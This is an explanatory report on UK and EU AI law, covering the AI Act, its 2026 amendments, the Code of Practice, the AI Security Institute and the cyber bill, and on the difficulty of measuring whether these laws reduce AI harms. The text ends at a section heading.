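# Can UK and EU AI legislation measurably reduce the harms and risks of AI?

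## What AI laws do the UK and the EU have?

Artificial intelligence (AI) legislation places duties on those who develop, sell or use AI systems, usually to prevent harm. The European Union has one general AI law, the AI Act of 2024, which covers all 27 member states and also binds foreign companies that offer AI there. The United Kingdom, which left the EU in 2020, has no equivalent. Its government relies on laws that Parliament wrote for other purposes, the regulators that enforce them, and the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models with their developers' cooperation. The harms at issue range from fake sexual images and unfair hiring decisions to cyberattacks and AI systems that escape human control.

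A legal duty protects people only if it changes what companies do and the change reaches those who would otherwise have been harmed. The duty also has to be in force, because companies may wait until then to comply, although they may prepare early. When the AI Act's rules apply therefore matters nearly as much as what they require, and some of the best-known ones will not apply until December 2027 or August 2028.

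### What the AI Act covers

The EU's AI Act sorts AI systems by how much harm their use could do. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, lists four levels of risk on its *AI Act* page. The highest level covers practices that the Act bans outright, and there are now nine of these. They include social scoring, using AI to read people's emotions at work or school, and scraping photographs in bulk from the internet or security cameras to build a facial recognition database.

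High-risk systems are the next tier below banned ones. They are legal, but the provider (the Act's word for whoever develops a system and puts it on the market) must first meet certain conditions. For example, the provider of software that sorts job applicants' CVs will have to manage the known risks, check the quality of the training data, keep technical records, and design the product so that a person can oversee it. A system can be high-risk because it is used in an area on the Act's list, such as hiring, exam marking or credit scoring, or because it is a safety component of a product that EU law already regulates, as with AI in robot-assisted surgery.

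Lighter transparency duties apply to systems that might deceive people. A customer-service chatbot must disclose that it is not human, and a company that publishes a deepfake must label it. Most other AI, such as spam filters, carries little or no risk in the Commission's view and is subject to few duties.

These rules all apply to AI systems, meaning finished products. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, the trained programs inside such products, because one model can be used in thousands of them. Providers of these models, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, must document certain information for the authorities and for companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements on 2 August* (2026).

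The Act places further duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models because of what it calls systemic risk. One example is the risk that a model could help an attacker break into a power company's network. The European Commission also lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), and the largest developers' flagship models are well above that threshold. Providers of models in this class must test them (including by trying to make them misbehave), assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft.

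These last duties prescribe a procedure. A provider has to assess and reduce the risk that its model helps somebody build a weapon, but the Act sets no numerical limit on the remaining risk. Each ban, by contrast, forbids a specific thing, and an outsider can in principle check whether it is still on sale.

### The 2026 amendments

The EU has amended its 2024 Act. The Commission proposed the amendments, known as the AI Omnibus, in November 2025, and they took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Their main effect was to delay the high-risk rules. The start date for listed areas such as hiring moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the date for regulated products moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

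The reason, according to the recitals (the explanatory preamble) of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), is that compliance had become more burdensome than lawmakers expected. This was because the technical standards companies would follow to comply were late, and so were the national authorities and the bodies that would check products.

Some smaller changes also loosened the Act:

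- Companies no longer have to ensure that their staff understand AI to a sufficient level. They must take measures to support the staff's learning.
- A narrower definition of "safety component" leaves out AI that only assists users, optimises performance or automates a task, even where it runs inside a regulated product.
- Medium-sized companies that have outgrown the usual EU definition of a small business get some of the relief that small firms already had.

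According to the same recitals, none of this lowers the level of protection. That is hard to accept for the period of the delay. Someone rejected by a biased CV sorter in early 2027 will be able to turn to data protection and equality law, but not to the high-risk rules that would have applied under the original timetable. The better defence of the delay is that rules without standards might have produced a lot of paperwork and little else, though this can no longer be tested.

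The Omnibus made the law stricter in one area by adding the ninth ban, which applies from 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The ban covers AI systems that produce realistic intimate or sexually explicit images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, and systems that produce child sexual abuse material. The obvious target is "nudification" apps, which turn an ordinary photograph into a fake nude.

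The wording covers much more than those apps, though. The European Parliament and Council explain in the recitals that a provider breaks the ban by marketing a system intended to make such material, or by marketing a general image generator without adequate safeguards if such output is foreseeable and reproducible. The recitals suggest safeguards such as cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, detecting abuse, and acting on reports of it. Adequate safeguards must match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the output or sufficiently reduce its likelihood, so the required standard should rise as techniques improve. Companies may still develop the underlying technical capability.

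A deployer (an organisation that uses an AI system in its work) breaks the ban only if it uses the system in order to make such material. The AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI privately, so a teenager who makes a fake nude of a classmate falls under national criminal law, although the company that supplied the tool may be in breach of the Act.

### When each part applies

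| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force, with its duties to follow in stages |
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models released from this date |
| 2 August 2026 | The AI Office's powers to enforce those duties; transparency rules for chatbots, deepfakes and other AI-generated content |
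| 2 December 2026 | The ban on systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material; machine-readable marking of output from generative systems already on the market before August 2026 |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models released before 2 August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for systems in listed areas, such as hiring and credit |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for systems built into regulated products |

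The entry for older general-purpose models comes from *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025). *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) reports the end of the grace period for marking AI output.

As of early December 2026, the ninth ban has been in force for a few days, and the duties on general-purpose models have been enforceable for four months. The high-risk rules, which contain most of the Act's measures against discrimination in jobs, credit and education, do not yet apply.

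### Powers and fines

The AI Office, a body within the European Commission, supervises providers of general-purpose models. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the Office can request technical documentation, run its own evaluations of a model, demand corrective steps and impose fines. It can also order a company to withdraw a model from the EU market. Providers' duties became legally binding in August 2025, but the Office could not use any of these powers for the first year.

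The Office also enforces the rules for some finished products. It covers systems built by the same company that made the underlying model, which include most well-known chatbots, and AI that is part of a very large online platform or search engine. National authorities oversee other companies' systems, such as a CV sorter from a small software company, and the European Data Protection Supervisor oversees the EU's own institutions. The European Commission acknowledges that this arrangement depends on member states appointing their authorities and giving them enough resources.

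To find out about breaches, the AI Office has set up a complaint form for the public, a secure channel for whistleblowers inside AI companies, and a channel for firms that build on someone else's model and suspect its provider of breaking the rules. A panel of 60 independent experts advises on the science.

Jarovsky notes that the maximum fine for a banned practice is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For breaches of the transparency rules or by providers of general-purpose models, the maximum is €15 million or 3%. In both cases, the percentage is the higher figure once turnover passes €500 million. A company with a turnover of €100 billion could face a fine of up to €7 billion for selling a banned system and up to €3 billion for breaching its duties as a provider of a general-purpose model. Actual fines might be a small fraction of these amounts.

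Besides the AI Act, the EU can apply the Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms, to AI. In January 2026, before the ninth ban existed, the Commission opened a formal investigation of the social network X under that law. The investigation concerns sexual images that people made with X's AI tool Grok, Help Net Security reports.

### What signing the Code of Practice does

The Act describes the duties of general-purpose model providers in broad terms, and a separate Code of Practice turns them into specific steps. Independent experts drafted the Code, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but providers must meet the Act's duties either way. Those that sign can show that they comply with the Act by following the Code, while others must show it by some other means. To encourage providers to sign, the Commission promises signatories less paperwork and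 more legal certainty.

The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Only providers of models with systemic risk need the safety chapter, and it is much the most demanding. Under it, as artificialintelligenceact.eu summarises the text, a signatory does roughly the following:

1. It writes a safety framework that defines tiers of risk, including at least one that its models have not reached, and gives the AI Office an unredacted copy.
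2. It identifies the systemic risks of each model, tests for them, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm could be.
3. It decides whether the risk is acceptable, with a safety margin for what the tests may have missed, and goes ahead with development or release only if it is.
4. It sends the AI Office a report on the model before release and updates the report as the risks change.
5. It monitors the model in use and reports serious incidents to tight deadlines, within two days where critical infrastructure is affected.

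The third step matters most, and in it the company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. The company has to justify these criteria, and the AI Office can object, but two companies could follow the Code faithfully and still accept quite different levels of risk.

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter and must show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta and China's leading developers are not on the list, but the Act still applies to them if they offer models in the EU.

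A second, unrelated code with a similar name covers the transparency of AI-generated content. More than 180 organisations had signed it by the start of August 2026, and the two codes' lists of signatories are easy to confuse.

### The UK's position

Britain's governing Labour Party once planned something closer to the EU's approach. *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill* (Jones, 2026) compares the party's 2024 manifesto, which promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", with what followed. The first King's Speech after the election, in which the monarch reads out the government's plans for legislation, said only that ministers would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation", and no bill appeared. *The King's Speech 2026* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists 37 bills to accompany the next speech,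 on 13 May 2026, and none of them is an AI bill.

Without an AI statute, the UK relies heavily on AISI. The government set it up in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Its more than 100 technical specialists test what advanced models can do and how well their safeguards hold, publish findings, and advise ministers. But no Act of Parliament gives AISI powers over companies. Developers can legally refuse it access to their models, and it cannot order fixes, delay releases or impose fines.

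In *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), the AI minister told Parliament on 12 October 2026 that the government had retained AISI's access to the most powerful models before release, after several weeks of "working closely with the labs and the US government". The minister said AISI was testing the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The AI Office would not have to negotiate in this way, because it can compel developers to hand over models. But AISI, which has no legal powers, had models to examine well before the AI Office gained that power, so it has not necessarily achieved less.

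Several older or broader laws do bind AI companies and their users in Britain.

The Online Safety Act 2023 requires online services that let users share content, and search engines, to assess and reduce the risk of illegal material and to protect children. The communications regulator, Ofcom, can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. The Act treats AI-made content on a social network like any other content. A chatbot can fall under the Act if it searches the web or lets users share material with each other, but one that only answers a single user does not fit the Act's 2023 definitions well.

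Data protection law applies whenever a company trains or runs AI on personal data. It also gives people safeguards when a computer alone makes a significant decision about them, such as refusing a loan. In the UK, the Information Commissioner enforces the law and can impose fines of up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover. A job applicant in London who is rejected by a CV sorter therefore has some protection, but the sorter didn't have to pass the kind of advance checks that the EU's high-risk rules will require.

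In England and Wales, the Protection of Children Act 1978 covers "pseudo-photographs" as well as photographs, so using AI to make a realistic image of child abuse is the same offence as making a photograph of it. Sharing an intimate image of an adult without consent is a crime even if the image is fake. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 also made it an offence to create such a fake or ask someone else to. The minister, Narayan (2026), counted this ban among his achievements in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, a speech at Imperial College London. These offences apply to the individual who makes, requests or shares the image, whereas the EU's new ban applies first to the company that supplies the generator.

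### October 2026 and the cyber bill

Pressure for stronger powers grew during 2026. In September members of the House of Lords called for emergency powers to shut down dangerous AI systems, an "AI kill switch", as Kelly (2026), in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, reported. The government's answer came in the package of 12 October. Most of it needs no new law:

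- An extended programme will use advanced AI to find weaknesses in the government's own computer systems. Two pilots had already dealt with 1,352 vulnerabilities across 18 departments.
- Officials will plan how to respond when AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, cause serious harm.
- The government will explore how British hardware expertise could help outsiders verify what AI developers claim about their systems.
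- An AI Taskforce under Lord Vallance reports directly to the prime minister on the wider programme.

In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), the minister told AI companies, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system." No British statute makes this a general duty. In the same announcement, he promised to "legislate wherever necessary".

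The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill comes closest to such legislation. It would tighten security rules for essential services, such as hospitals and utilities, and their suppliers. A regulated organisation would have to notify its regulator within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident and send a fuller report within 72 hours, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). Data centres and companies that manage other firms' computer systems would also have to warn affected customers. These reporting rules were not written with AI in mind, but on 12 October ministers said they were considering how to bring AI into the scheme, including the risk that a system escapes human control, and how organisations could report near misses.

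A week later, on 19 October, the government tabled an AI amendment. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says the amendment is meant to help the government understand how AI security incidents happen and stop them from recurring. Smith (2026), a critic, argues in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that it would do much more. If an energy company or a data centre relies on an AI model, the model's developer could count as a critical supplier wherever it is based. Ministers could then inspect the developer, require it to test its models and penalise it for refusing. Smith also objects that Parliament would have had hardly any time to debate the change. If Smith is right, the amendment would give Britain its first legal power over the companies that build the most advanced models, but only when essential services use those models.

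None of this is law yet. The House of Commons considered the Lords' amendments to the bill on 24 November 2026, and the Lords are due to consider the Commons' changes on 7 December, Business Quarter reports. After the bill passes, the government plans to consult industry and make secondary legislation before the AI provisions are complete.

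## What would count as a measurable improvement?

The EU's ninth ban has changed the law, and the British cyber bill may soon do the same. A change in the law is an improvement only if something gets better for people that would not have got better anyway. For AI, it is hard to measure both whether things have got better and whether the law is the reason.

### Harm and risk

Harm is damage that has already happened, such as when a woman finds a fake nude of herself online. Risk is harm that may happen, usually calculated as the probability of a harmful event multiplied by its severity. For example, a 2% yearly chance that a hospital's AI dosing system injures 1,000 patients is a risk of 20 injuries a year.

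Suppose a safety rule halves that chance to 1%. The risk falls to 10 injuries a year, but the hospital's records would probably not show it. Over five years, the chance of no injuries at all rises from about 90% to about 95%, so the likeliest record is zero with or without the rule. (For an event that has never happened anywhere, even the starting figure of 2% would be a guess.)

Harm can also fall while risk stays about the same. If the police arrest a prolific maker of fake nudes, fewer people are harmed this year. But the tool he used is still online, and the probability that somebody else will use it may barely have changed.

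The AI Act defines risk as a "combination" of the probability of harm and its severity, which need not mean multiplying them. Multiplication gives one certain death the same risk as a one-in-a-thousand chance of a thousand deaths, though a legislator might reasonably worry more about the second. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, argue that the Act implies a severity-first approach. They also note that the European Commission has not presented a specific method for calculating risk. Such a method would be hard to write because the Act protects fundamental rights as well as health and safety, and it is much less clear how to score the severity of an unfair trial than how to count injuries in a hospital.

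The missing method matters because companies assess some of the risks themselves. The provider of a product in one of the Act's listed areas, such as hiring, can keep it out of the high-risk class by judging that it poses no significant risk. Gasiola and colleagues warn of "risk hacking", in which a company chooses its measurements to get its product into a lower risk class without making anyone safer.

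### From the regulator to the public

In *Listening · Learning · Leading* (2015), the law professor Cary Coglianese describes regulation as a chain of causes that starts with the regulator and ends with conditions in the world. For the EU's ban on systems that make fake nudes, the links might look like this:

1. **Organisation:** The AI Office hires people who know how to test image generators.
2. **Action:** It tests a large developer's generator, finds that the safeguards are weak, and threatens a fine.
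3. **Behaviour:** The developer adds filters and retrains the model to refuse.
4. **Intermediate outcome:** The generator produces fewer sexual images of real people.
5. **Ultimate outcome:** Fewer people discover fake nudes of themselves.

Any step in the chain can fail. The filters might be easy to get around, or users might switch to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without filters. The developer would then have complied fully with the law without reducing the number of victims. Coglianese puts public opinion on a separate branch of the chain, since a well-publicised fine could raise trust in the AI Office even if just as many fakes were circulating.

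International rankings of AI policy mostly measure the start of this chain. For example, the policy chapter of Stanford University's AI Index counts laws that mention AI, and Oxford Insights' Government AI Readiness Index scores governments on their preparations. A country could rise in such a ranking by passing a law that nobody enforced. A count of British AI statutes also leaves out AISI's testing. Esty (2015), writing about regulators in general, treats laws passed, budgets and staff numbers as inputs, and would judge an environmental agency by whether the air and water got cleaner.

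Measures of company behaviour come closer to measuring harm to the public, but many assess only the product. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) collected 791 measures of AI ethics from 257 academic papers. Some 57% assessed the model, 43% its output and only a quarter how people interact with that output, with some measures counted in more than one group. A typical measure compares how often lending software approves applicants from different groups. Safety engineers call a large gap a hazard, a condition that could lead to harm. The harm occurs when a bank follows the software and refuses someone a loan. Rismani and colleagues found little guidance on how large a gap should prompt a change. Their main search ended in 2023, so it missed most of the recent tests of chatbots and agents.

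Anyone can check whether a company has published a summary of its training data, but it takes much more work to find out whether fewer people were hurt. Evaluations of AI regulation can therefore end up measuring paperwork instead of harm. Coglianese retells an old joke about this kind of mistake, in which a drunk loses his keys in a car park and searches under a streetlamp because the light is there.

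### Compared with what?

If the number of victims falls after a law takes effect, the law caused only the part of the fall that would not have happened without it. Nobody can directly observe the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the law.

Difference-in-differences is a way to estimate it from a place where the law does not apply. Say that harm falls from 100 cases a year to 80 where the law applies, and from 100 to 90 elsewhere. A simple before-and-after comparison would credit the law with a fall of 20. But cases fell by 10 even without the law, perhaps because newer models were better at refusing. The estimated effect is therefore

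(80 − 100) − (90 − 100) = −10,

or a fall of 10 cases. With counts this small, chance alone could easily produce a gap of that size.

The method assumes that the two places would have followed the same trend without the law, even if they started at different levels. "The same trend" could mean the same change in the number of cases or the same percentage change. If cases fell from 100 to 80 in the place with the law and from 50 to 45 in the other, assuming the same change in number gives an estimate of 15 cases prevented, because cases would have fallen to 95 without the law. Assuming the same percentage change gives an estimate of 10, because cases would have fallen to 90. The evaluator has to choose between these assumptions and defend the choice.

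AI adds a further complication because most of the world uses the same few models. A company that changes its model to satisfy the EU may well release the change everywhere to avoid the cost of maintaining two versions. Suppose this caused half of the improvement elsewhere in the first example. Without the law, cases in both places would have fallen only to 95. The law would then have prevented 15 cases at home and 5 abroad, but the calculation would still give 10. The more cases a law prevents abroad, the more this comparison understates its effect.

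Comparisons between companies can make the law look more effective than it is. Coglianese warns that firms joining a voluntary programme are often those already inclined to do what it requires. If the 21 companies that signed the whole Code of Practice caused fewer incidents than the rest, the Code might be working, or careful companies might be more likely to sign.

Coglianese distinguishes measurements of the regulator, measurements of the world, and evaluations that link the two. He argues that only these evaluations can establish whether a regulation works. They are slow and expensive, so he recommends keeping a few going at any time rather than trying to evaluate everything. Governments have tended to neglect this kind of work. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Processes Around the World* (2014) describes an OECD report that urged governments to do more to find out which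 of their regulatory procedures work.

### The available counts

All of these methods need a count of harm, and nobody keeps a complete one. Three public collections start from news reports: the AI Incident Database, where anyone can submit an event; a monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly rich countries; and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's AI Incident Tracker. Hotlines, police forces and the AI Act's reporting duties produce separate records.

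| Record | Who reports | What it tends to miss | Can it be split by country? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | The public and the database's editors, mainly from news stories | Harm that no journalist covers | Roughly, from the places that entries mention |
| OECD monitor | Software that scans the news | Harm that no journalist covers | Mostly, as most entries have a country label |
| MIT tracker | AI models that classify the AI Incident Database's reports | Everything the database misses | No better than the database |
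| Hotlines for abuse images | The public and hotline analysts | Images that stay in private chats | By where the image is hosted, but often not by where the victim lives |
| Police records | Victims, witnesses and officers | Victims who stay silent; use of AI that nobody notes | Yes, but countries define offences differently |
| AI Act serious-incident reports | Companies | Incidents that a company overlooks or considers minor | Within the EU only |

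The AI Incident Database numbers each event, so its growth is easy to follow. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2025) listed 101 new entries for August to October 2025. Atherton's February 2026 roundup listed 108 for November to January, and there were 109 for February to April, judging by the numbering. The August 2026 roundup, which ends at Incident 1618, listed 148 for May to July.

Much of that jump came from how the editors worked. At least 15 of the 148 entries concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people, because fake videos around its election led Atherton to search back through the local press. Those 15 make up more than a third of the increase. Other entries in the batch describe older incidents, including a wrongful arrest in Maryland in 2021. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. Since one person's search found so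 many cases in Kosovo, a similar search of the local press in Poland or Portugal would probably find many more that the database has missed.

Entries also vary widely in how much harm they cover. One entry covers a Texas student who reportedly posted a fake nude of a classmate, and another covers a New Jersey man who allegedly published hundreds of albums of fake pornography. A law that stopped the man would prevent far more harm than one that stopped the student, but either would lower the count by one.

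Booth (2026) reported that incidents in the AI Incident Database rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the 2025 count had passed the previous year's total by October. However, Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) cautions that editors keep revising the figures for past years. The database also tracks the lag between each incident and its first report. Because of this lag, the most recent months will usually look better than they were. Anyone who compares the months before August 2026 with the months just after could mistake late reporting for a success of the AI Act.

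The OECD's collection, the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, is much larger because software finds and labels the stories. It had about 18,935 entries in November 2026. These include hazards, which the OECD defines as events that could plausibly lead to harm. One entry that month concerned a fraudster in Britain who used ChatGPT to forge documents for a fake £154 million takeover bid. Another concerned Microsoft's lobbying against a US ban on Chinese data-centre parts, though according to the entry's own summary, nobody reported actual harm. The monitor also listed a forecast of job losses in Germany over the next 15 years. An evaluator would have to remove the hazards before using the total as a count of harm.

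The OECD monitor's total doesn't rise steadily. Its page showed about 17,629 entries beside a story dated 14 September 2026, and about 17,048 beside a story dated two days later. The monitor labels entries by country, which makes it the most convenient of the three collections for comparing Britain with EU members. But a country with more newspapers, or more reporters interested in AI, may appear to have more harm.

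The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* takes all its incidents from the AI Incident Database and uses AI models to sort them by type of harm, severity and the AI Act's risk levels. An earlier version put 3% of reported incidents in the Act's banned category and 35% in the high-risk one. If those shares are about right, most reported incidents would still occur even if the Act prevented every incident in those two categories, which are its strictest.

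These labels are not very reliable, though. For the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two expert reviewers independently classified ten incidents. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance, their agreement was 0.31 for the severity of harm and 0.56 for the AI Act's risk levels. The researchers then compared eight AI models with the reviewers' agreed answers, and four of the models did worse than chance on the AI Act levels. After the researchers rewrote the instructions, one model, Claude Opus 4.6, reached the human standard, but they tested it on the same ten incidents they had used to improve the instructions.

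Hotline and police records are more direct evidence of harm to victims, but their counts also depend on how cases are found and recorded. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, takes reports of child sexual abuse images from the public and searches for them itself. More analysts or better search tools can therefore raise its count even if no more images exist. The police learn of offences largely from people who come forward, and an officer recording a fake nude may not note whether the offender used AI or ordinary editing software. Both kinds of record also depend on someone recognising a fake, and analysts and officers may miss a growing share as AI images become harder to tell from photographs.

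The AI Act's serious-incident reports could fill some of these gaps because they do not depend on journalists or victims. The Act defines a serious incident as one that involves death, serious damage to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. For now, providers of the most capable general-purpose models file these reports, since the high-risk rules do not yet apply. The reports go to the authorities, not the public, and the company first decides whether an event is serious enough to report.

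Britain has no matching duty, so nobody can use these reports to compare it with the EU. Even if Britain adopts one through the cyber bill, different definitions could make a comparison meaningless. Coglianese describes a review of pipeline safety in Alberta that set out to compare the province's leaks with those elsewhere. The reviewers gave up because each jurisdiction had its own rules on which incidents companies had to report.

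### Counts and rates

Even a perfect count of incidents could mislead, because people are using AI more and more. Suppose reported incidents rise from 100 to 150 while use triples from 1 million tasks to 3 million. The rate then falls from 100 incidents per million tasks to 50, so people could use the same figures to argue that AI is causing more incidents or that it has become safer.

Which figure matters depends on the purpose. The rate is the better guide to whether a rule made products safer, but a falling rate does not help the people affected by the 50 additional incidents. The rate can also fall simply because low-risk use grows. If all the extra use is spell-checking, the average task becomes safer even though the dangerous tasks are just as dangerous as before.

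The denominator of a harm rate has to fit the harm. Miles driven works well for driverless cars, and the number of job applications works well for CV sorters. For fake nudes, victims per 100,000 residents would be more informative than victims per user of an image generator, because most victims are not users. According to the OECD monitor's page, AI incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a proportion of all AI news. That proportion is a poor measure of safety because it would also fall if newspapers ran more stories about AI companies' share prices.

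Reporting laws also distort incident counts. Suppose 100 incidents happen each year and companies disclose 20 of them. A new law makes reporting compulsory, which raises the disclosure rate to 60%, and also prevents a quarter of all incidents. Companies then disclose 45 of the remaining 75, so the official count more than doubles even though the law reduced harm. Heavy penalties could instead lower the count, if companies respond to them by not disclosing incidents.

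### When is an improvement enough?

A law can reduce harm and still do too little, or impose burdens that outweigh its benefits. Critics often call AI regulation inadequate but disagree about what would be adequate.

Clarke (2026), in *Application of the Regulatory Design and Evaluation Framework*, judges the AI Act largely by its design, scoring it against 16 criteria. The bans get 37%, the high-risk rules 30% and the transparency rules 24%. He considers the duties on general-purpose models too slight to score. His main objection is that the exceptions are so broad and vague that companies can design their products around the rules. Clarke calls the scoring subjective, and he chose test cases that would expose loopholes. He published the scores in January 2026, before the high-risk rules were in force, so his marks for their outcomes are predictions.

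The Act itself uses a different standard, requiring providers of high-risk systems to bring the remaining risk down to an "acceptable" level. Gasiola and colleagues interpret the whole Act as weighing people's rights against the legitimate purposes of those who build and use AI, and then the reduction in risk against the burden of regulation. On this view, a law may be adequate even if lawmakers knowingly leave some harm in place. Clarke would see a broad exemption as a defect, but a defender of the Act could see it as the result of that weighing.

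Official bodies have not agreed on an aim that would settle such disputes. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2026) analysed 13 documents from the EU, the OECD, the United Nations and similar bodies, and grouped the 157 concepts it identified into ten themes. It notes that ideas of successful AI differ and sometimes conflict. A regulator that counts rapid adoption as success will accept more harm than one that puts fundamental rights first.

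This disagreement is partly about values, so more data would not remove it. Coglianese argues that someone has to choose the measures, decide how much each one counts, and set a pass mark, preferably in public and with reasons. For the ban on fake nudes, the Commission could announce in advance how large a fall in victims would count as success. The AI Act sets no such target, so an evaluator who found that the ban had prevented one case in nine, as in the example of 80 cases instead of 90, would have no official standard for judging that result.

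## Why expect the legislation to reduce risk, and why doubt it?

People who expect AI legislation to reduce risk usually cite one of several mechanisms. Fines might deter carelessness, and disclosure rules might let regulators, buyers and courts act on what companies reveal. A common rule might stop companies from gaining an advantage by skipping safety work, and other countries might adopt the EU's rules. These arguments are largely independent, so if one fails, the others can still hold.

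### Fines

A company that cares only about money will comply with a law if the probability of a penalty times its size is greater than the cost of compliance. Take a developer with a turnover of $50 billion. The maximum fine for breaching the duties on general-purpose models is 3% of that, or $1.5 billion. If the developer thinks it has a 5% chance of receiving the maximum fine, the expected cost of breaking the law is

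0.05 × 0.03 × $50 billion = $75 million.

On these figures the developer would spend up to $75 million on compliance. The result depends heavily on the probability:

| Chance of the maximum fine | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | $1.5 million |
| 1% | $15 million |
| 5% | $75 million |
| 20% | $300 million |
| 50% | $750 million |

A developer facing compliance costs of $100 million complies only if it puts the chance of the maximum fine above about 6.7%. This assumes that compliance removes the risk of a fine. If a company that tries to comply still has a 1% chance of a fine, because it may misread a vague rule, then complying saves $60 million in the 5% case, not $75 million. Regulators also rarely start at the maximum. If the developer expects a fine one-tenth as large as the maximum, every figure in the table falls by a factor of ten.

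Fines protect people only if companies believe the regulator is likely to discover a breach, the fine is big enough to matter, and the cheapest way to avoid it also makes people safer. The first condition is currently the weakest. The AI Office has been able to fine providers only since August 2026, so companies have hardly any record from which to estimate their chance of being caught. *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* (Uuk, 2026) puts the Office's staff at more than 125, spread over all its tasks. National authorities will enforce the rules for most high-risk systems, and *The AI Act, one year on* (P.Sol.) reported that only fourteen countries had notified theirs.

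Some companies had already made this calculation. For *“Simplifying” European AI Regulation*, Hacker, Kilian and Costas (2025) held 15 interviews and a workshop with companies and campaign groups in autumn 2025, and found that some firms were deliberately putting off compliance until supervisors existed. Maria Zerhusen of Empion, an HR company, complained that firms like hers were spending heavily on compliance "while others simply ignore it because there are no enforcement authorities yet". The delays made the law less effective in 2025, but they support the theory, because those firms saw almost no chance of a penalty and behaved as the formula predicts. They might well comply once somebody can fine them.

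The same developer also risks having its model removed from the EU market. If it earns a fifth of its revenue in the EU, a 1% chance that the AI Office removes the model for a year means an expected loss of $100 million in revenue. That is more than the $75 million above, though revenue is not profit.

Deterrence works less well for catastrophes because a company cannot pay more than it owns. A disaster that costs society $1 trillion could look much the same to its shareholders as one that costs $100 billion. The AI Act partly avoids this problem because the AI Office can fine a provider for skipping a risk assessment even if nothing has gone wrong. AISI cannot fine anyone, so in Britain the deterrence argument applies mainly to areas that older laws cover, such as data protection and online safety.

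### Disclosure

A regulator who reads a provider's test results can notice that an important test is missing. A hospital can choose the diagnostic tool with fewer errors, and an injured patient can use the provider's records in court. But the information has to be accurate, and someone who can act on it has to read it.

Buyers are not yet making much use of the information available under the AI Act. Companies told Hacker and colleagues that customers had begun to mention compliance in their tenders, but vaguely. Tiplu, which makes medical software, described clauses requiring a product to meet all legal requirements that may apply, now and in the future. Such a clause may help a hospital's lawyers if something goes wrong, but doctors cannot learn from it how often the software makes mistakes.

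The public has even less information. Campaigners in the same interviews complained that most of the documentation would go to the authorities and not be made public. The EU's planned public database of high-risk systems should help, but the Commission has delayed it to mid-to-late 2027, according to *Civil society warns EU AI Act delays weaken critical safeguards* (Henning, 2026).

Suing over damage caused by AI will be harder in the EU than the Commission first planned, because it has withdrawn its proposed AI Liability Directive. The proposal, published in September 2022, still required claimants to show fault. But it would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence and, in some circumstances, presume facts in the claimant's favour unless the company disproved them. Mondaq's *Virtual and Digital Health Digest March 2025* (2025) reports that Members of the European Parliament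 and industry objected to the directive as an unnecessary burden on top of the AI Act and a new product liability law. The Commission announced in its 2025 work programme that it would drop the proposal, and formally withdrew it in October 2025.

The revised product liability directive covers software. A claimant must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the company was careless. This may suit a patient injured by faulty software. A job applicant rejected by a biased CV sorter would find the law much harder to use, and the withdrawn directive might have helped her more.

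### When do documents make a product safer?

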